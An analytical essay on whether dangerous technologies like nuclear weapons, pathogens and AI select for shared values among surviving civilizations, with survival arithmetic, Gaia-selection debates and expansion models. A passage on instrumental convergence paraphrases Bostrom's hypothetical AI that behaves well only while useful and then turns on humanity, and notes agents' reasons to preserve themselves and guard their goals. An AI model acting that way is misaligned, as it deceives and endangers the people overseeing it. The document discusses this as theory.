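# Whether dangerous technologies select for particular values in the civilizations that survive

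## The claim and the terms it uses

Existentially hazardous technologies are those that can destroy or permanently cripple the civilization that has them. Nuclear weapons and engineered pathogens are the usual examples, and many people now add advanced artificial intelligence. If certain traits make a civilization less likely to ruin itself with these technologies, those traits should be more common among civilizations that survive for a long time than among civilizations in general. Several writers go further and expect the survivors to resemble one another in what they value. The idea interests people who search for extraterrestrial intelligence and people who think about the very long future, because both would like to know what an old and powerful civilization wants.

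The claim grew out of the Fermi paradox: the galaxy has so many stars and planets that other civilizations ought to be visible, yet astronomers see none. In *Pale Blue Dot* (1994), Carl Sagan supposed that perhaps many civilizations destroy themselves, while those prudent enough to set limits on what may be done survive. *Would contact with extraterrestrials benefit or harm humanity?* (Baum, Haqq-Misra and Domagal-Goldman, 2011) argued that noncooperation is risky, so noncooperative civilizations may tend to die out early, and one that has lasted long enough to explore the galaxy may have left aggression behind. The paper offered this as a reason to suspect that aliens would be friendly, but added that evolution might also take less pleasant paths.

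Caspar Oesterheld states the claim most plainly in *Civilizational filters and distribution of values in the multiverse*, a set of notes to his 2017 paper *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making*. He starts from the Great Filter, the economist Robin Hanson's name for a step, somewhere between dead matter and space colonization, that almost nothing gets past. If that step comes early, say at the formation of the first cells, it mostly just makes civilizations rare. If it comes after civilizations have developed their own values, it changes the distribution of values, because values that commonly lead to extinction, collapse or stagnation end up with less power than values that lead to space colonization. Oesterheld calls all of this speculative.

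### The argument in steps

Written out, the argument runs as follows.

1. Some technologies can destroy or permanently cripple the civilizations that invent them.
2. Civilizations differ in traits that make this more or less likely.
3. Those traits last.
4. So the survivors have the protective traits more often than civilizations in general.
5. So advanced agents, being survivors or the creations of survivors, partly agree in their values.

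Step 1 depends on how dangerous technology is, which people dispute. Milan Ćirković summarizes the philosopher Nick Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis as the claim that technological development under conditions like today's will probably devastate civilization. The argument requires only a danger that destroys some civilizations but not others, since a technology that destroys all of them, or none, leaves the mix of traits unchanged.

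Whether step 2 holds depends on the kind of danger. Civilizations can do almost nothing about supernovae, so Oesterheld expects supernovae to favour no particular value system. Unforeseeable technological accidents would be almost as neutral, although civilizations that run fewer experiments would have fewer of them. War is different because peaceful civilizations plausibly fight fewer wars.

Step 3 requires the trait to last as long as the danger does, and step 5 requires it to last beyond that, into the period when the civilization is advanced. If a republic keeps the peace for two centuries and then becomes an aggressive empire with the same arsenal, its peacefulness protects it only for those two centuries. Our knowledge of how customs and institutions persist comes from human history, which covers one species and a few thousand years. Lock-in is also possible, meaning that a civilization's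 values or institutions can no longer change for a very long time. A catastrophe may leave a civilization alive but with different values. Oesterheld points out that, in that case, whatever values catastrophes tend to produce will shape some of the future.

If those three steps hold, step 4 follows almost by arithmetic. It describes selection by survival, in which a trait becomes more common only because some entities last longer than others, without any of them reproducing. Even a writer sympathetic to the claim can think this effect is small. Riché (2025), in *the convergent path to the stars*, presents a case for expecting the founders of space-faring civilizations to have a fairly narrow range of characteristics. Self-destruction is part of that case because it tends to remove civilizations that are bad at cooperating. But Riché judges such filters much weaker than a series of competitive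 races, between species, regions, states, companies and finally individuals, in which the winner takes nearly everything.

The main difficulty is step 5, which does not follow from step 4 without a further premise that the protective traits are themselves values or reliably come with particular values. The conclusion is a form of value convergence, the claim that agents with different origins come to hold similar final values. A final value is something an agent wants for its own sake and not as a means. Convergence is partial when the agents agree on some of their final values. *Convergence and Compromise*, from the research organization Forethought, discusses whether most people with power would come to understand accurately what makes the future good and would care about bringing it about. Partial convergence is a much weaker condition, since survivors could agree on only a few values,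 and those could be bad.

People still go from step 4 to step 5 without the extra premise. Borisenko (2026), in *Strategy for the Search for Communicative Benevolent Extraterrestrial Intelligence*, argues that hostile civilizations will be rare because a planet with cooperative neighbours can rely on collective defence and a hostile planet cannot. He then calls the remaining civilizations "benevolent" and bases a plan for contacting them on that description. Even if the military reasoning is right, it supports only the claim that planets refrain from attacking while others can punish them. An older paper on the same subject, *Too Damned Quiet?* (2011), is more careful. It treats respect for alien cultures and "enlightened self-interest" as separate reasons for an advanced species to leave others alone. It expresses doubt that either is safe to assume, because everything alive has presumably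 evolved to compete for scarce resources, but leaves open the possibility that self-interest is enough.

### Final values, behaviour and institutions

The word "values" in this debate often covers three different things: final values in the sense just given, behaviour (what a civilization does), and institutions (the standing rules and offices that determine who may decide what).

Three hypothetical states illustrate the distinction. Each has owned nuclear bombs for a century and never used one. Conscience restrains the first, where leaders and the public think it would be monstrous to burn a city, whatever the advantage. Fear restrains the second, whose leaders have no such scruple and would have bombed their neighbour decades ago if it could not bomb them back. Deadlock restrains the third, where some leaders are bloodthirsty and some are gentle, but a launch needs the consent of four offices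 that have never all agreed. An observer with a complete record of launches could not tell these states apart.

If the neighbour's bombs stopped working, the state of conscience would go on as before and the fearful state would attack. The deadlocked state's response would depend on who held the four offices that year and whether somebody had found a way to amend the law.

Whether a war kills people depends on how people behave, so survival selects directly for behaviour, and for values and institutions only so far as they produce that behaviour. Motives still matter, because over a long enough time something like the failure of a neighbour's bombs will remove the threat of retaliation, and behaviour will then depend on whether conscience or fear had been preventing an attack. Even so, it is not obvious that conscience is the better protection over the long run, since consciences change between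 generations and fear may work well for as long as somebody can retaliate.

The literature has other examples of one behaviour with several sources. Baum and colleagues note that people protect ecosystems either because they depend on them (conservationism) or because they value the ecosystems themselves (preservationism). Conservationism would give visitors from another planet no reason to spare a forest they did not need. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) asks why an agent with no rivals might decline to develop some technology. Apart from cost and lack of use, the reasons he finds are much like those of the three states. The agent might have a final value that forbids the technology, it might doubt its own stability and worry about weapons that would make a breakup worse, or it might have made a binding commitment that still holds after becoming inconvenient.

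### Cooperation, restraint and centralization

The traits that survival is most often said to favour are cooperation, restraint and centralization. Cooperation means bearing a burden for a joint benefit when one could leave that burden to others, as when a country pays for disease surveillance that also protects its neighbours. Restraint means not building, not using or not expanding a capability one could have. Centralization means that few actors make the decisions about dangerous capabilities. Its extreme form is a singleton, which Bostrom's *What is a Singleton?* (2006) defines as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level, able to prevent threats to its own supremacy and to control the main features of its domain.

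Cooperation and restraint are patterns of behaviour, and centralization is an institution. None of them is a final value, so even if survivors tend to have all three, they may not want the same things.

The three don't have to go together, either. A tyranny can be restrained. A world dictator might close every laboratory able to make a new pathogen, for fear that a rebel would get hold of one. That world is safer from plague than a free one might be, though its subjects cooperate only in the sense that they obey. A cooperative world can also be reckless. Its nations might trust one another, share their data and jointly fund an enormous experiment that none could have paid for alone, and the experiment could kill everybody. Centralization can reduce the danger or add to it. A single ruler has no arms race to run, which removes one strong motive for building dangerous things, but no rival or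 ally can object when the ruler makes a mistake.

The more ways there are to survive a danger, the less one can infer about a civilization from its survival. Oesterheld asks what would go along with peacefulness if war were the main filter. He tentatively lists democracy, capitalism, tolerance of differences in values, having fewer such differences, a world government, and global authoritarianism. If even two societies as different as a tolerant democracy and a global autocracy can survive the same danger, the survivors have peace in common and perhaps little else.

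### Why minds might differ in ends and agree on means

The standard reason to doubt that advanced agents share final values is the orthogonality thesis. Bostrom states it as the claim that almost any level of intelligence could in principle be combined with almost any final goal. By intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and choosing means to ends. An artificial agent could excel at all of these and have counting the grains of sand on Boracay as its only final goal.

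One ground for the thesis is David Hume's view that beliefs move people to act only when combined with a desire. If so, learning more facts would not by itself give an agent new ends. Bostrom also gives an argument that does not depend on Hume. Even if moral facts exist and motivate anyone who fully grasps them, an agent might plan superbly but lack the faculty needed to grasp them. He borrows from Derek Parfit the example of a man who cares about all his future pains except those that will fall on a Tuesday. This man may be an excellent planner even if he is irrational.

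Bostrom allows some weak constraints on the orthogonality thesis: a very dim system may be unable to hold complicated goals, and a mind that urgently wants to be stupid may not stay intelligent for long. More importantly, the thesis concerns what is possible. Armstrong defends a narrower version in *General Purpose Intelligence*, where he begins by trying to show that superintelligent agents with essentially arbitrary goals can exist, first as theoretical constructions and then as physically possible machines. Even if he succeeds, it doesn't follow that such agents are common, and selection by survival is a claim about what is common. Orthogonality therefore undermines the argument that values converge because any sufficiently clever civilization becomes kind, but it doesn't rule out convergence because unkind civilizations die out.

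It also applies less strongly to evolved creatures than to machines. Bostrom would not be surprised to find aliens with motives related to food, injury, predators and offspring, or a social species that showed in-group loyalty and resented free-riders. Evolution might therefore have given biological civilizations some shared values well before any dangerous technology appeared. Surviving the technology would not have caused this partial convergence.

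The companion idea, instrumental convergence, is that some things are useful for nearly any goal, which gives a reason to expect similar behaviour from agents with different goals. An agent that wants something in the future is usually more likely to get it if it still exists, so it has a reason to preserve itself even if it doesn't value its own existence. Bostrom also argues that agents have reason to keep their final goals unchanged, improve their reasoning, and acquire better technology and more resources. By the same argument, a civilization devoted to prayer and one devoted to racing would both have reason to avoid extinction, and so to cooperate or hold back where the alternative is extinction.

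One complication is that the list that contains self-preservation also contains technology and resources, and pursuing those works against restraint. Which has more influence depends on the circumstances, and Bostrom concedes that powerful rivals complicate the reasons for pursuing these goals in ways nobody yet fully understands. The other complication is that an agent keeps using a means only while it works, as with the fearful state whose neighbour has lost its bombs. Bostrom's example is an agent that wants only to calculate digits of pi and behaves well because good behaviour currently yields more digits. Once it expects to get more digits by destroying humanity, it turns on humanity at once.

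An agent that guards its final goals will not normally make cooperation one of them merely because cooperation has been useful. Bostrom describes an exception. Partners may refuse a deal with an agent they cannot trust, so the agent might turn keeping its promises from a tactic into a final goal. This requires that the agent can rewrite its own goals and that others can check the change. It is one of the few mechanisms that could supply the premise missing from step 5.

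Bostrom's later draft, *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host* (2024), is more open to convergence. He suggests that advanced civilizations might come to share preferences because similar forces shaped their development, or because societies with AI advisers and reliable means of redesigning themselves drift toward the same values. Alternatively, they might coordinate on common norms while their preferences still differ. Human societies have not converged very far, but he does not count this as strong evidence against shared preferences, since the material and technological conditions of life have yet to change profoundly. That is a fair reply to an objection, but it gives no positive reason to think that such a change will bring values together.

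## How survival alone changes which traits are common

Suppose a thousand civilizations invent the same dangerous technology. Half are careful, and 80% of those survive, compared with 20% of the careless ones. That leaves 400 careful civilizations and 100 careless ones, so the careful share has risen from 50% to 80%, even though no civilization changed its ways or had descendants.

The general rule is:

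share among survivors = earlier share × survival probability ÷ average survival probability

The average covers the whole population, so here the rule gives 0.5 × 0.8 ÷ 0.5 = 0.8. This is Bayes' theorem with survival as the evidence. A distant observer who knows these figures and knows that a given civilization has survived should be 80% confident that it is careful.

### Danger that lasts for centuries

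Dangerous technologies usually threaten a civilization more than once. A country with nuclear weapons, for example, runs some risk every year it keeps them. The hazard rate is the chance per year that a civilization ends, given that it has lasted so far. If the hazard rate is a constant h, the probability of lasting T years is exp(−hT), which is e (about 2.718) raised to the power −hT. At 1% a year, a civilization has a 37% chance of lasting a century and less than a 1% chance of lasting five centuries. At 0.1% a year, the chances are 90% and 61%.

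If one population contains both kinds, reckless (1% a year) and cautious (0.1% a year), the result depends heavily on how many were cautious at the start.

| Years of danger | Cautious share, starting from 50% | Cautious share, starting from 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 71% | 2.4% |
| 500 | 99% | 48% |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | 99% |

Even a tenfold difference in risk makes an initially rare trait only slightly more common after a century. Over T years, the ratio of cautious to reckless civilizations grows by a factor of exp(0.009T), where 0.009 is the gap between the two hazard rates, so the ratio doubles every 77 years. If there is initially one cautious civilization for every 99 reckless ones, the two groups become equally common after about 510 years.

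Real hazard rates probably vary, and may be highest while a technology is new. This hardly changes the calculation, because only the accumulated hazard matters. A short, severe crisis changes the mix of surviving civilizations as much as a long, mild one if the difference in hazard between the groups adds up to the same total.

The rule also confirms that a risk everyone shares, such as supernovae, favours no particular trait. Suppose asteroids and supernovae added another 1% a year to both groups' hazard rates. Over 500 years, this would multiply each group's survival by exp(−5), or about one in 150. The factor appears in both the numerator and the denominator of the rule, so it cancels. In the population that began half cautious, 0.2% of the original civilizations would survive instead of 31%, but 99% of the survivors would still be cautious. An empty galaxy is therefore weak evidence about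 the survivors' character, since it could be empty for reasons unrelated to character.

### A limit on how much survival can sort

Relative entropy, the usual measure of how far one distribution has moved from another, can express in bits the most a filter could shift the mix of traits. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers were equally likely.

Let p be the original share of some type of civilization, q its share among survivors, s its survival probability and S the average survival probability. The relative entropy of the survivors to the original population is the average of log2(q/p), taken over the survivors. By the rule above, q/p equals s/S, so:

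relative entropy = log2(1/S) + average of log2(s)

No survival probability exceeds 1, so log2(s) is never positive and the relative entropy is at most log2(1/S). It reaches that limit only if luck plays no part, so that each type is certain either to survive or to die out. If one civilization in ten survives, the relative entropy is at most 3.3 bits.

That is little more information than the answers to three evenly balanced yes-or-no questions, and a detailed description of what a civilization wants would take far more. The share of any single trait is similarly limited, because it can grow by a factor of at most 1/S. If one civilization in ten survives, a trait that began at 1% can reach at most 10%. The cautious minority in the table rose from 1% to 48% only because nearly 99% of civilizations died.

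Real filters would fall short of the limit. In the population that began half cautious, 31% of civilizations survive for 500 years, so the limit is 1.7 bits. The actual shift is 0.9 bits because many cautious civilizations also die. Adding the asteroids and supernovae raises the limit to 8.9 bits but doesn't change the actual shift.

Survival alone can make a very rare trait common only if almost all civilizations die out. Suppose that almost every civilization has an annual hazard rate of 0.1% and one in a million has a rate of 0.01%. The safer civilizations would make up half of the survivors after about 15,000 years, but only one civilization in 2.3 million would be left by then. There would probably be no survivors unless the galaxy had produced many millions of civilizations.

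Survivors could still share many values. Evolution may have given them some in common, and some traits may tend to occur together. If peaceful civilizations nearly always valued the arts, a filter on war would make both traits common without using extra bits, because knowing that a civilization was peaceful would already tell you that it very likely valued the arts. So anyone who expects survivors to share a long list of values needs evidence that values occur together in this way, and a harsh filter doesn't provide it.

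### What the rule requires

Biologists have worked out much of the theory of selection without reproduction while debating the Gaia hypothesis. James Lovelock and Lynn Margulis proposed in the 1970s that life keeps the Earth habitable by regulating its climate and chemistry. The Earth has no offspring, so explaining this regulation by selection requires knowing what selection can do through survival alone. *The evolution of Gaia(s)* (Lenton 2025) gives three conditions for selection without reproduction. The members of a population must differ, the differences must affect how common each variant becomes, and the differing properties must persist to some degree over time. The argument about civilizations relies on all three conditions, and each can fail.

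If all civilizations are equally careful, survival cannot make careful ones more common. Variation can also run out. Boyle, Moody and colleagues (2025) point out in *Persistence selection between simulated biogeochemical cycle variants* that without replication and mutation, selection may be limited to the variants that existed at the start. For example, if no civilization has ever devised a reliable way to monitor its laboratories, the deaths of civilizations will not produce one, however many die.

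It is easy to misidentify which trait helped a group survive. *Function, chance and purpose in the biosphere* (Hermida and Okasha, 2025) describes a hypothetical case in which grey squirrels forage better than red ones and eventually drive them extinct. The grey species survives because individual grey squirrels outcompete individual red ones, not because of any property of the species as a whole. We could make a similar mistake about civilizations. Suppose that most of the cautious ones happened to live in oceans. Ocean-dwellers would be unusually common among the survivors because of their caution, but an observer might conclude that living in an ocean helps a civilization survive. That rule would give the right shares of survivors for this population but predict badly for any population in which ocean-dwellers were not especially cautious.

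A trait that protects against extinction may have arisen for another reason. Hermida and Okasha give the example of animals that leave their birthplace to avoid inbreeding. This spreads the species over a wider range, which may protect it from extinction. They argue that selection between species can favour the wide range even though it began as a by-product. Similarly, a government might close private laboratories to please a state monopoly. If the closures prevented a plague, they would become more common among surviving civilizations.

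If traits do not last, selection can make them only so common, however long the danger continues. If the cautious and reckless civilizations in the earlier example each switch from one kind to the other at random, about once in a thousand years on average, the cautious share levels off at about 90%. If they switch about once a century, it levels off at about 61%, because reckless civilizations reappear almost as fast as the danger removes them. Selection by survival can therefore make a type of constitution much more common if it lasts for millennia, but it has very little effect on how common a policy is if the policy changes every few generations.

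### Learning, and starting again

Suppose all the children in a school class are unusually good at music. Hermida and Okasha, who take the example from the philosopher Elliott Sober, consider two explanations. The children may have had intensive training from an early age, or the class may admit only those who pass a difficult music exam. The training would explain why these children play well, whereas the exam would explain why the class contains these children and not others.

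Selection by survival can look like learning, in which a civilization has a narrow escape and becomes wiser. In the population that began half cautious, the average hazard rate among the survivors falls from 0.55% a year at the start to 0.36% after one century and 0.11% after five, because the less cautious civilizations tend to die out sooner. Someone who could see only the average might conclude that civilizations mature with age, even though each civilization's own hazard rate stays the same.

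The limit of log2(1/S) does not apply to learning, which can change every civilization without killing any. If civilizations that face the same danger usually learn the same lesson, they could become far more alike than survival alone would make them. But evidence for this would have to come from how civilizations learn, not from how many survive.

We can't tell selection from luck with only one case. Hermida and Okasha compare the problem to tossing a coin weighted towards heads. If it lands heads on a single toss, the result doesn't show whether the weighting made the difference. The same problem affects any conclusion drawn from humanity's survival since 1945.

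A single system can also fail and recover many times. If it keeps rearranging itself, it will tend to be found in a stable state, because stable arrangements last longer than fragile ones. *Survival of the Systems* (Lenton, Kohler and colleagues, 2021) calls this sequential selection. Ross Ashby demonstrated the principle in the 1940s with a machine called the homeostat. Whenever one of its variables left a set range, the machine rewired itself at random until it reached an arrangement that kept them all within range.

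Complex systems tend on average to become more stable, with longer and longer intervals between upheavals, if something carries over from one collapse to the next. Lenton explains that if every collapse wipes out all trace of the past, each new arrangement is random and there can be no overall trend towards stability.

One case from human history is the northern Pueblo region of the American Southwest, where Lenton and colleagues count at least four attempts at a stable political order before about 1300. Each ended in violence, a marked fall in inequality and the breakup of communities, but a large part of the population and its customs survived. The order that emerged around 1300 was relatively stable until the Spanish disrupted it two centuries later. People may have learned from the earlier collapses, but none of those had involved a European invasion.

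Existentially hazardous technologies pose a more basic difficulty. Sequential selection works only if the system recovers after each disaster, and a civilization cannot recover from the worst ones. Smaller disasters might still provide useful practice, but only to the extent that they resemble the worst ones. Boyle and colleagues raise the same problem about planets, where the theory relies on the debatable assumption that no reset ends life altogether.

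### Whether this counts as natural selection

The geneticist Richard Lewontin gave the standard conditions for natural selection: individuals vary, the variants survive and reproduce at different rates, and offspring resemble their parents. The Earth does not reproduce, so by this standard Gaia could not have evolved by natural selection. In *Darwinizing Gaia*, Doolittle (2025) proposes relaxing these conditions to count differences in persistence as well as in reproduction, and to treat a thing's resemblance to its earlier self as a form of inheritance. He argues that natural selection is just an increase in the frequency of the selected types, which can happen because the others disappear.

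The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith is unpersuaded, and describes selection without reproduction as "a pale analogue of the Darwinian process". Hermida and Okasha, who quote him, take a view between his and Doolittle's. They accept selection by survival in any population whose members vary, and mention independent origins of life across the universe as a possible example. But they reject it for the Earth, which has no such population. They also argue that survival can explain why a trait has persisted or become more common, but not how it first arose.

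Some participants think the name hardly matters. Lenton suspects that Lewontin would have refused to call his three conditions natural selection, and says he is concerned only with what they can explain. Arthur and Wilkinson (2026), in *Does Gaia Need to Be Darwinized?*, defend Gaia but find it unhelpful to try to make it Darwinian. They call selection by survival "(almost) a tautological observation", since it amounts to saying that things that survive have properties that enable them to survive. They think it becomes a real explanation when the surviving things also change.

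They are right about the name, but the arithmetic for civilizations is the same whatever we call it. Civilizations are also a better case than Gaia if there have been many of them. But Godfrey-Smith's objection points to a real weakness. Reproduction allows selection to build on its earlier results, because a slightly better eye spreads through a population and one of its many copies then improves again. *Selection for Function, Persistence, and Darwinian Evolution* (Thomas, Hamant and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes persistence coupled with growth or reproduction, which allows improvements to accumulate, from persistence alone, whose effects tend to be more transient. If an old civilization has an intricate set of safeguards, its own people must have developed them. The deaths of other civilizations only made such safeguards more common among the survivors.

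Another complication arises when competitors can affect one another. Boyle and colleagues simulated two overlapping routes by which living things recycle a nutrient. The by-products of one route built up until they changed the climate, and the new climate suppressed a species on which the other route depended. The first route took over, although selection among individual organisms never favoured its genes over its rival's. The takeover also lowered the average level of the nutrient. Boyle and colleagues compare this to the rise of oxygen on the early Earth, when photosynthesis made most of the planet uninhabitable for organisms that could not tolerate the gas. Their best guess at the probability of the whole chain of events is about one in 20, so the process is probably limited to rare, major upheavals.

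In the simulation, one route outlasted the other by ruining its surroundings. The survival rule, as applied so far, assumes that civilizations don't affect each other's risk. If they can reach one another, some will survive because they destroyed their neighbours, and longevity would then be a poor sign of peacefulness.

### When survivors also expand

Counting civilizations gives a tiny one as much weight as an enormous one. If the question is which values shape most of the future, the survival rule needs another factor:

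share of influence = earlier share × survival probability × expansion ÷ average of survival × expansion

Suppose 100 civilizations have survived. Ninety are restrained and hold one star system each, and ten are expansive and hold 100 each. The restrained civilizations make up 90% of the survivors but hold 90 of the 1,090 systems, or about 8%.

The limit on information arose because survival probability can't exceed 1, but expansion has no such limit. A gap of 0.9 percentage points in the annual hazard rate would take about 510 years to offset a hundredfold difference in size, and the gap may not last that long. Armstrong and Sandberg (2013) note in *Eternity in six hours* that a civilization spread over only a few stars remains vulnerable to supernovae and other large disasters. Expansion reduces that risk, so expansive civilizations may soon also be safer.

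The 8% figure depends on the assumption that civilizations which hold back from dangerous technology also hold back from settling other stars, but a civilization could ban engineered pathogens and still fill the galaxy. The astronomer Michael Papagiannis argued in 1984 that only civilizations which gave up material growth would survive, and that the galaxy would fill with "stable, highly ethical and spiritual civilizations". *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (Hanson 1998) quotes this as an example of intuitive social theory and presents an economic model in which selection favours nearly the opposite traits.

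In Hanson's model, small ships called seeds land at oases such as stars, where they found colonies that grow and launch more seeds. Colonists differ in their values, or their values can change, and each colony chooses its own strategy. Nobody can enforce a claim to an empty oasis, so it goes to whoever arrives first. Let N be the number of seeds a colony launches and A the number it must launch for one to arrive safely. An average colony at the frontier, where there are still plenty of empty oases, founds N/A new colonies.

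If N/A is regularly greater than one, some colonies could sacrifice part of their growth for speed, by launching sooner or sending their seeds further, and still maintain their numbers. Their descendants would pull ahead and become the new frontier. This can continue until N/A falls to one, when no colony can go faster without its line dying out. The leading colonists must therefore travel at the highest average speed they can sustain. They use whatever supports rapid growth and move on, which Hanson compares to a wildfire that consumes the kindling and leaves the slow-burning trunks.

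Colonies produce new colonies, so this selection involves reproduction, and its effects can accumulate over generations. A civilization might survive its most dangerous centuries through great restraint and still, many generations of colonies later, have no restraint left at its frontier. Hanson concludes that the leading colonists would mainly value whatever keeps them in the lead. The model requires only that they act in ways that keep them there, and a colony could also race because it wanted the territory for something else.

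Armstrong and Sandberg doubt that this selection would have time to work. Hanson's colonists make short hops, so selection has many generations to act on. If a civilization instead launched probes directly at every galaxy it could reach, its furthest colonies might be only two steps from the original culture. Armstrong and Sandberg argue that this leaves little opportunity for values to drift towards speed and makes the whole project easier to control from the centre. *Space races*, a paper on settling the universe quickly, notes, however, that this long-range model is not optimized for speed, so competition within a civilization might still lead to other strategies.

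Armstrong and Sandberg expect expansion for a different reason, which doesn't require generations of selection. A civilization stays at home only if nobody in it is both willing and able to leave, so a single group can start the expansion. Among humans, they identify several groups that would already go if they could, including space enthusiasts, some religious groups, and utilitarians who want to spread value across the universe. Criminals and persecuted minorities might also leave to escape.

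The less energy a launch takes, the smaller the group that could carry it out. Of the designs Armstrong and Sandberg consider with a 30-gram self-copying machine aboard each probe, the one that uses the most energy would need six hours of the Sun's output to launch probes to every galaxy within range. A faction with a thousandth of the Sun's power could do it in 250 days. But if the machine had to weigh 500 tonnes, their upper bound, the same launch would take 11,400 years of the Sun's entire output, and only something close to a whole civilization could attempt it. A faction that wanted just a few nearby stars would need far less energy with either machine.

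### Whether one civilization could stop the race

Both arguments assume that nobody can forbid the departures. Hanson's paper leaves coordination among colonies for future work, and Hanson (2008) later wrote that the mix of personalities among our descendants depends on how strongly they coordinate their behaviour during a crucial era. A civilization that acted as one could set a speed limit, reserve some stars and punish anyone who broke the rules. The strategies that win under competition would then never get started.

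Enforcement would have to reach as far as the fugitives could travel. Because the universe is expanding, a fast enough ship with a head start can get beyond any pursuit. Armstrong and Sandberg infer that the surest way to prevent an escape is to station "police probes" across most of the reachable universe before any fugitives arrive, even if the civilization has no other use for the territory. A civilization committed to leaving the stars alone might therefore have to occupy them. In the earlier example, it would then control as much territory as any expansive civilization, rather than a single system like each of the 90, though it would leave most of that territory untouched.

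This works only against a civilization's own members, because civilizations with separate origins have made no agreement with it. Armstrong and Sandberg suggest that each might be content to leave the universe empty but fear that somebody else will seize it. Since seizing it first takes few resources, each has a reason to do so. They also think direct long-range settlement makes it more plausible that one civilization would keep the same motives across all its colonies, but they find it perhaps hard to believe that every civilization would develop the same motives independently.

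When a civilization began could matter more than its character in determining which values become common. Armstrong and Sandberg find that early civilizations can reach far more of the universe than late ones. If one early survivor claims most of a region and keeps its values fixed, most of that region's future will reflect the values of a civilization picked from the survivors largely by the accident of timing. Even if 99% of survivors were cautious, there would be a 1% chance that this one was reckless, and any values that survival had not selected for or against could be almost anything.

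## What different kinds of dangerous technology require

Selection by survival favours whatever lowers the hazard rate, and what lowers it depends on how a technology endangers a civilization. The best-known classification is in Bostrom's 2019 paper *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, which compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it, and nobody can put a ball back. According to the hypothesis, continued technological development will eventually produce a set of capabilities that make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless civilization leaves what Bostrom calls the semi-anarchic default condition.

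In that condition, states cannot reliably stop an individual or small group from doing something nearly everyone condemns, and no institution can reliably settle disputes between states when their vital security is at stake. People's motives also vary widely. Many actors care a lot about money, power or comfort, and a few, whom Bostrom calls the apocalyptic residual, would destroy civilization even if they would suffer greatly themselves. He leaves open whether the hypothesis is true but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

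Bostrom's threshold for devastation is the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in global economic output that lasts over a decade. That death toll would be more than double the combined share killed by the two world wars and the Spanish flu. But a civilization could cross this threshold several times and still recover, and selection by survival removes only civilizations that never recover. The stricter version of Bostrom's hypothesis, which concerns extinction and permanent ruin, is therefore the relevant one here.

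Bostrom lists four ways to stabilize a vulnerable world: restrict technological development, change the distribution of people's motives, establish extremely effective preventive policing, or establish effective global governance. He expects only limited help from the first two. He argues that policing and governance together would be enough for most vulnerabilities, though he acknowledges both could be abused. Only changing motives acts directly on values, and how much it could achieve depends on how many actors could cause a disaster and how many of them would have to hold back.

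### Mass destruction within anyone's reach

In 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. Atomic bombs turned out to need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to produce. In his "easy nukes" thought experiment, Bostrom supposes that a battery, a metal object and some glass would have been enough. Szilard would have wanted to keep this secret, but he could hardly persuade other physicists to stop publishing without telling them why. A government could close the physics departments, but some of the dismissed researchers would work out the reason. It could confiscate glass and batteries, but probably only after several cities had been destroyed. In Bostrom's optimistic version, people abandon the cities and live without electricity or glass, under constant police raids and on-the-spot executions. In the pessimistic one, factions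 fight nuclear civil wars until nobody can assemble a bomb.

The more destructive a weapon is, the harder it can be to make and still threaten civilization. If five semi-skilled people needed a year to make one small nuclear bomb, most cities would probably survive. If the same team could make a pathogen that killed billions after a single release, Bostrom thinks civilization would probably fall within a few years.

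Suppose that N actors could each devastate civilization, and that each has an independent chance p of doing so in a given year. The probability that civilization gets through the year is:

(1 − p)^N

If each of the nine states that have nuclear weapons has a 0.1% chance of using them in a given year, the chance that none does is 99.1%. If a million people each have a one-in-a-million chance of using a dangerous technology in a given year, the chance that none does is 37%, even though each person is a thousand times less likely to act than each state. For that chance to reach 99.1%, each person's chance of acting would have to fall about 111-fold, to roughly nine in a billion.

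If N people have access to a technology and each has a small probability p of acting, the hazard rate is roughly N × p. Halving N therefore lowers the hazard as much as halving p. Limiting access is a form of centralization, and it can work without changing what anyone wants.

*Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations* (Sotos, 2017) extends the formula over many years. The median survival time is about 0.7 ÷ (N × p) years, or 77 years for the nine states and about eight months for the million people. To estimate how many people might one day be able to exploit a dangerous genetic technique, Sotos counted the people who published scientific articles on such techniques from 2008 to 2015. He found about 1.5 million, nearly 180,000 of whom had written five or more. He concedes that far fewer people actually engineer organisms, and his values for p are assumptions. But even if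 only 10,000 people had the means and each had a one-in-ten-million chance of using it in a given year, civilization would have a 1% chance of ending within ten years.

The formula also assumes that everyone is equally likely to act. Sotos points out that for a given average likelihood, this is the best case for survival, and that one capable person who is certain to act is enough to end civilization. If all the danger in the example of a million people came from one such person, the chance of surviving the year would be zero instead of 37%. Survival therefore depends on the worst few people, and we may learn almost nothing about them from the values of the typical citizen. A much nastier civilization that guarded its laboratories could outlast a kind one with a single murderous biologist.

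Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to the apocalyptic residual, which would mean over 8,000 people today. He suggests that halving this group might reduce this type of risk by only 5–10%. Nobody knows how many attackers a new technology would need to devastate civilization. It could be one or thousands, and he treats each power of ten as roughly equally likely. Halving the residual helps only if the number needed lies between the new total and the old one. On a logarithmic scale, a halving covers about 0.3 of a power of ten, so if the uncertainty spans four powers of ten, it prevents about 0.3 ÷ 4, or 7.5%, of the disasters.

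This estimate applies when many dangerous people have access. If only a thousand laboratory workers could use the technology, probably none of them would be dangerous, and halving the frequency of destructive motives would roughly halve the risk. Bostrom therefore thinks screening staff could help during the first few years, while a technique still needs specialized equipment.

By the same arithmetic, the survivors of such a danger need not be gentle. Suppose that almost all civilizations are gentle enough to halve the hazard rate in the million-person example, from 1 to 0.5 a year, while one civilization in a million instead restricts access and cuts the rate to 0.001 a year. After 30 years, fewer than one in three million of the gentle civilizations would remain, and the restrictive ones would outnumber them by about three to one.

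### A few powerful actors

Some technologies are dangerous because they give powerful actors a reason to attack. Nuclear strategists widely believe that missile submarines made the Cold War more stable, because neither side could expect to escape retaliation by destroying the other's submarines in a surprise attack. Bostrom imagines a world of "safe first strike", in which submarines are easy to track and missile launches are hard to detect, so whoever struck first might come through almost unharmed. A state with no wish to conquer anyone might still attack because it expected to be attacked.

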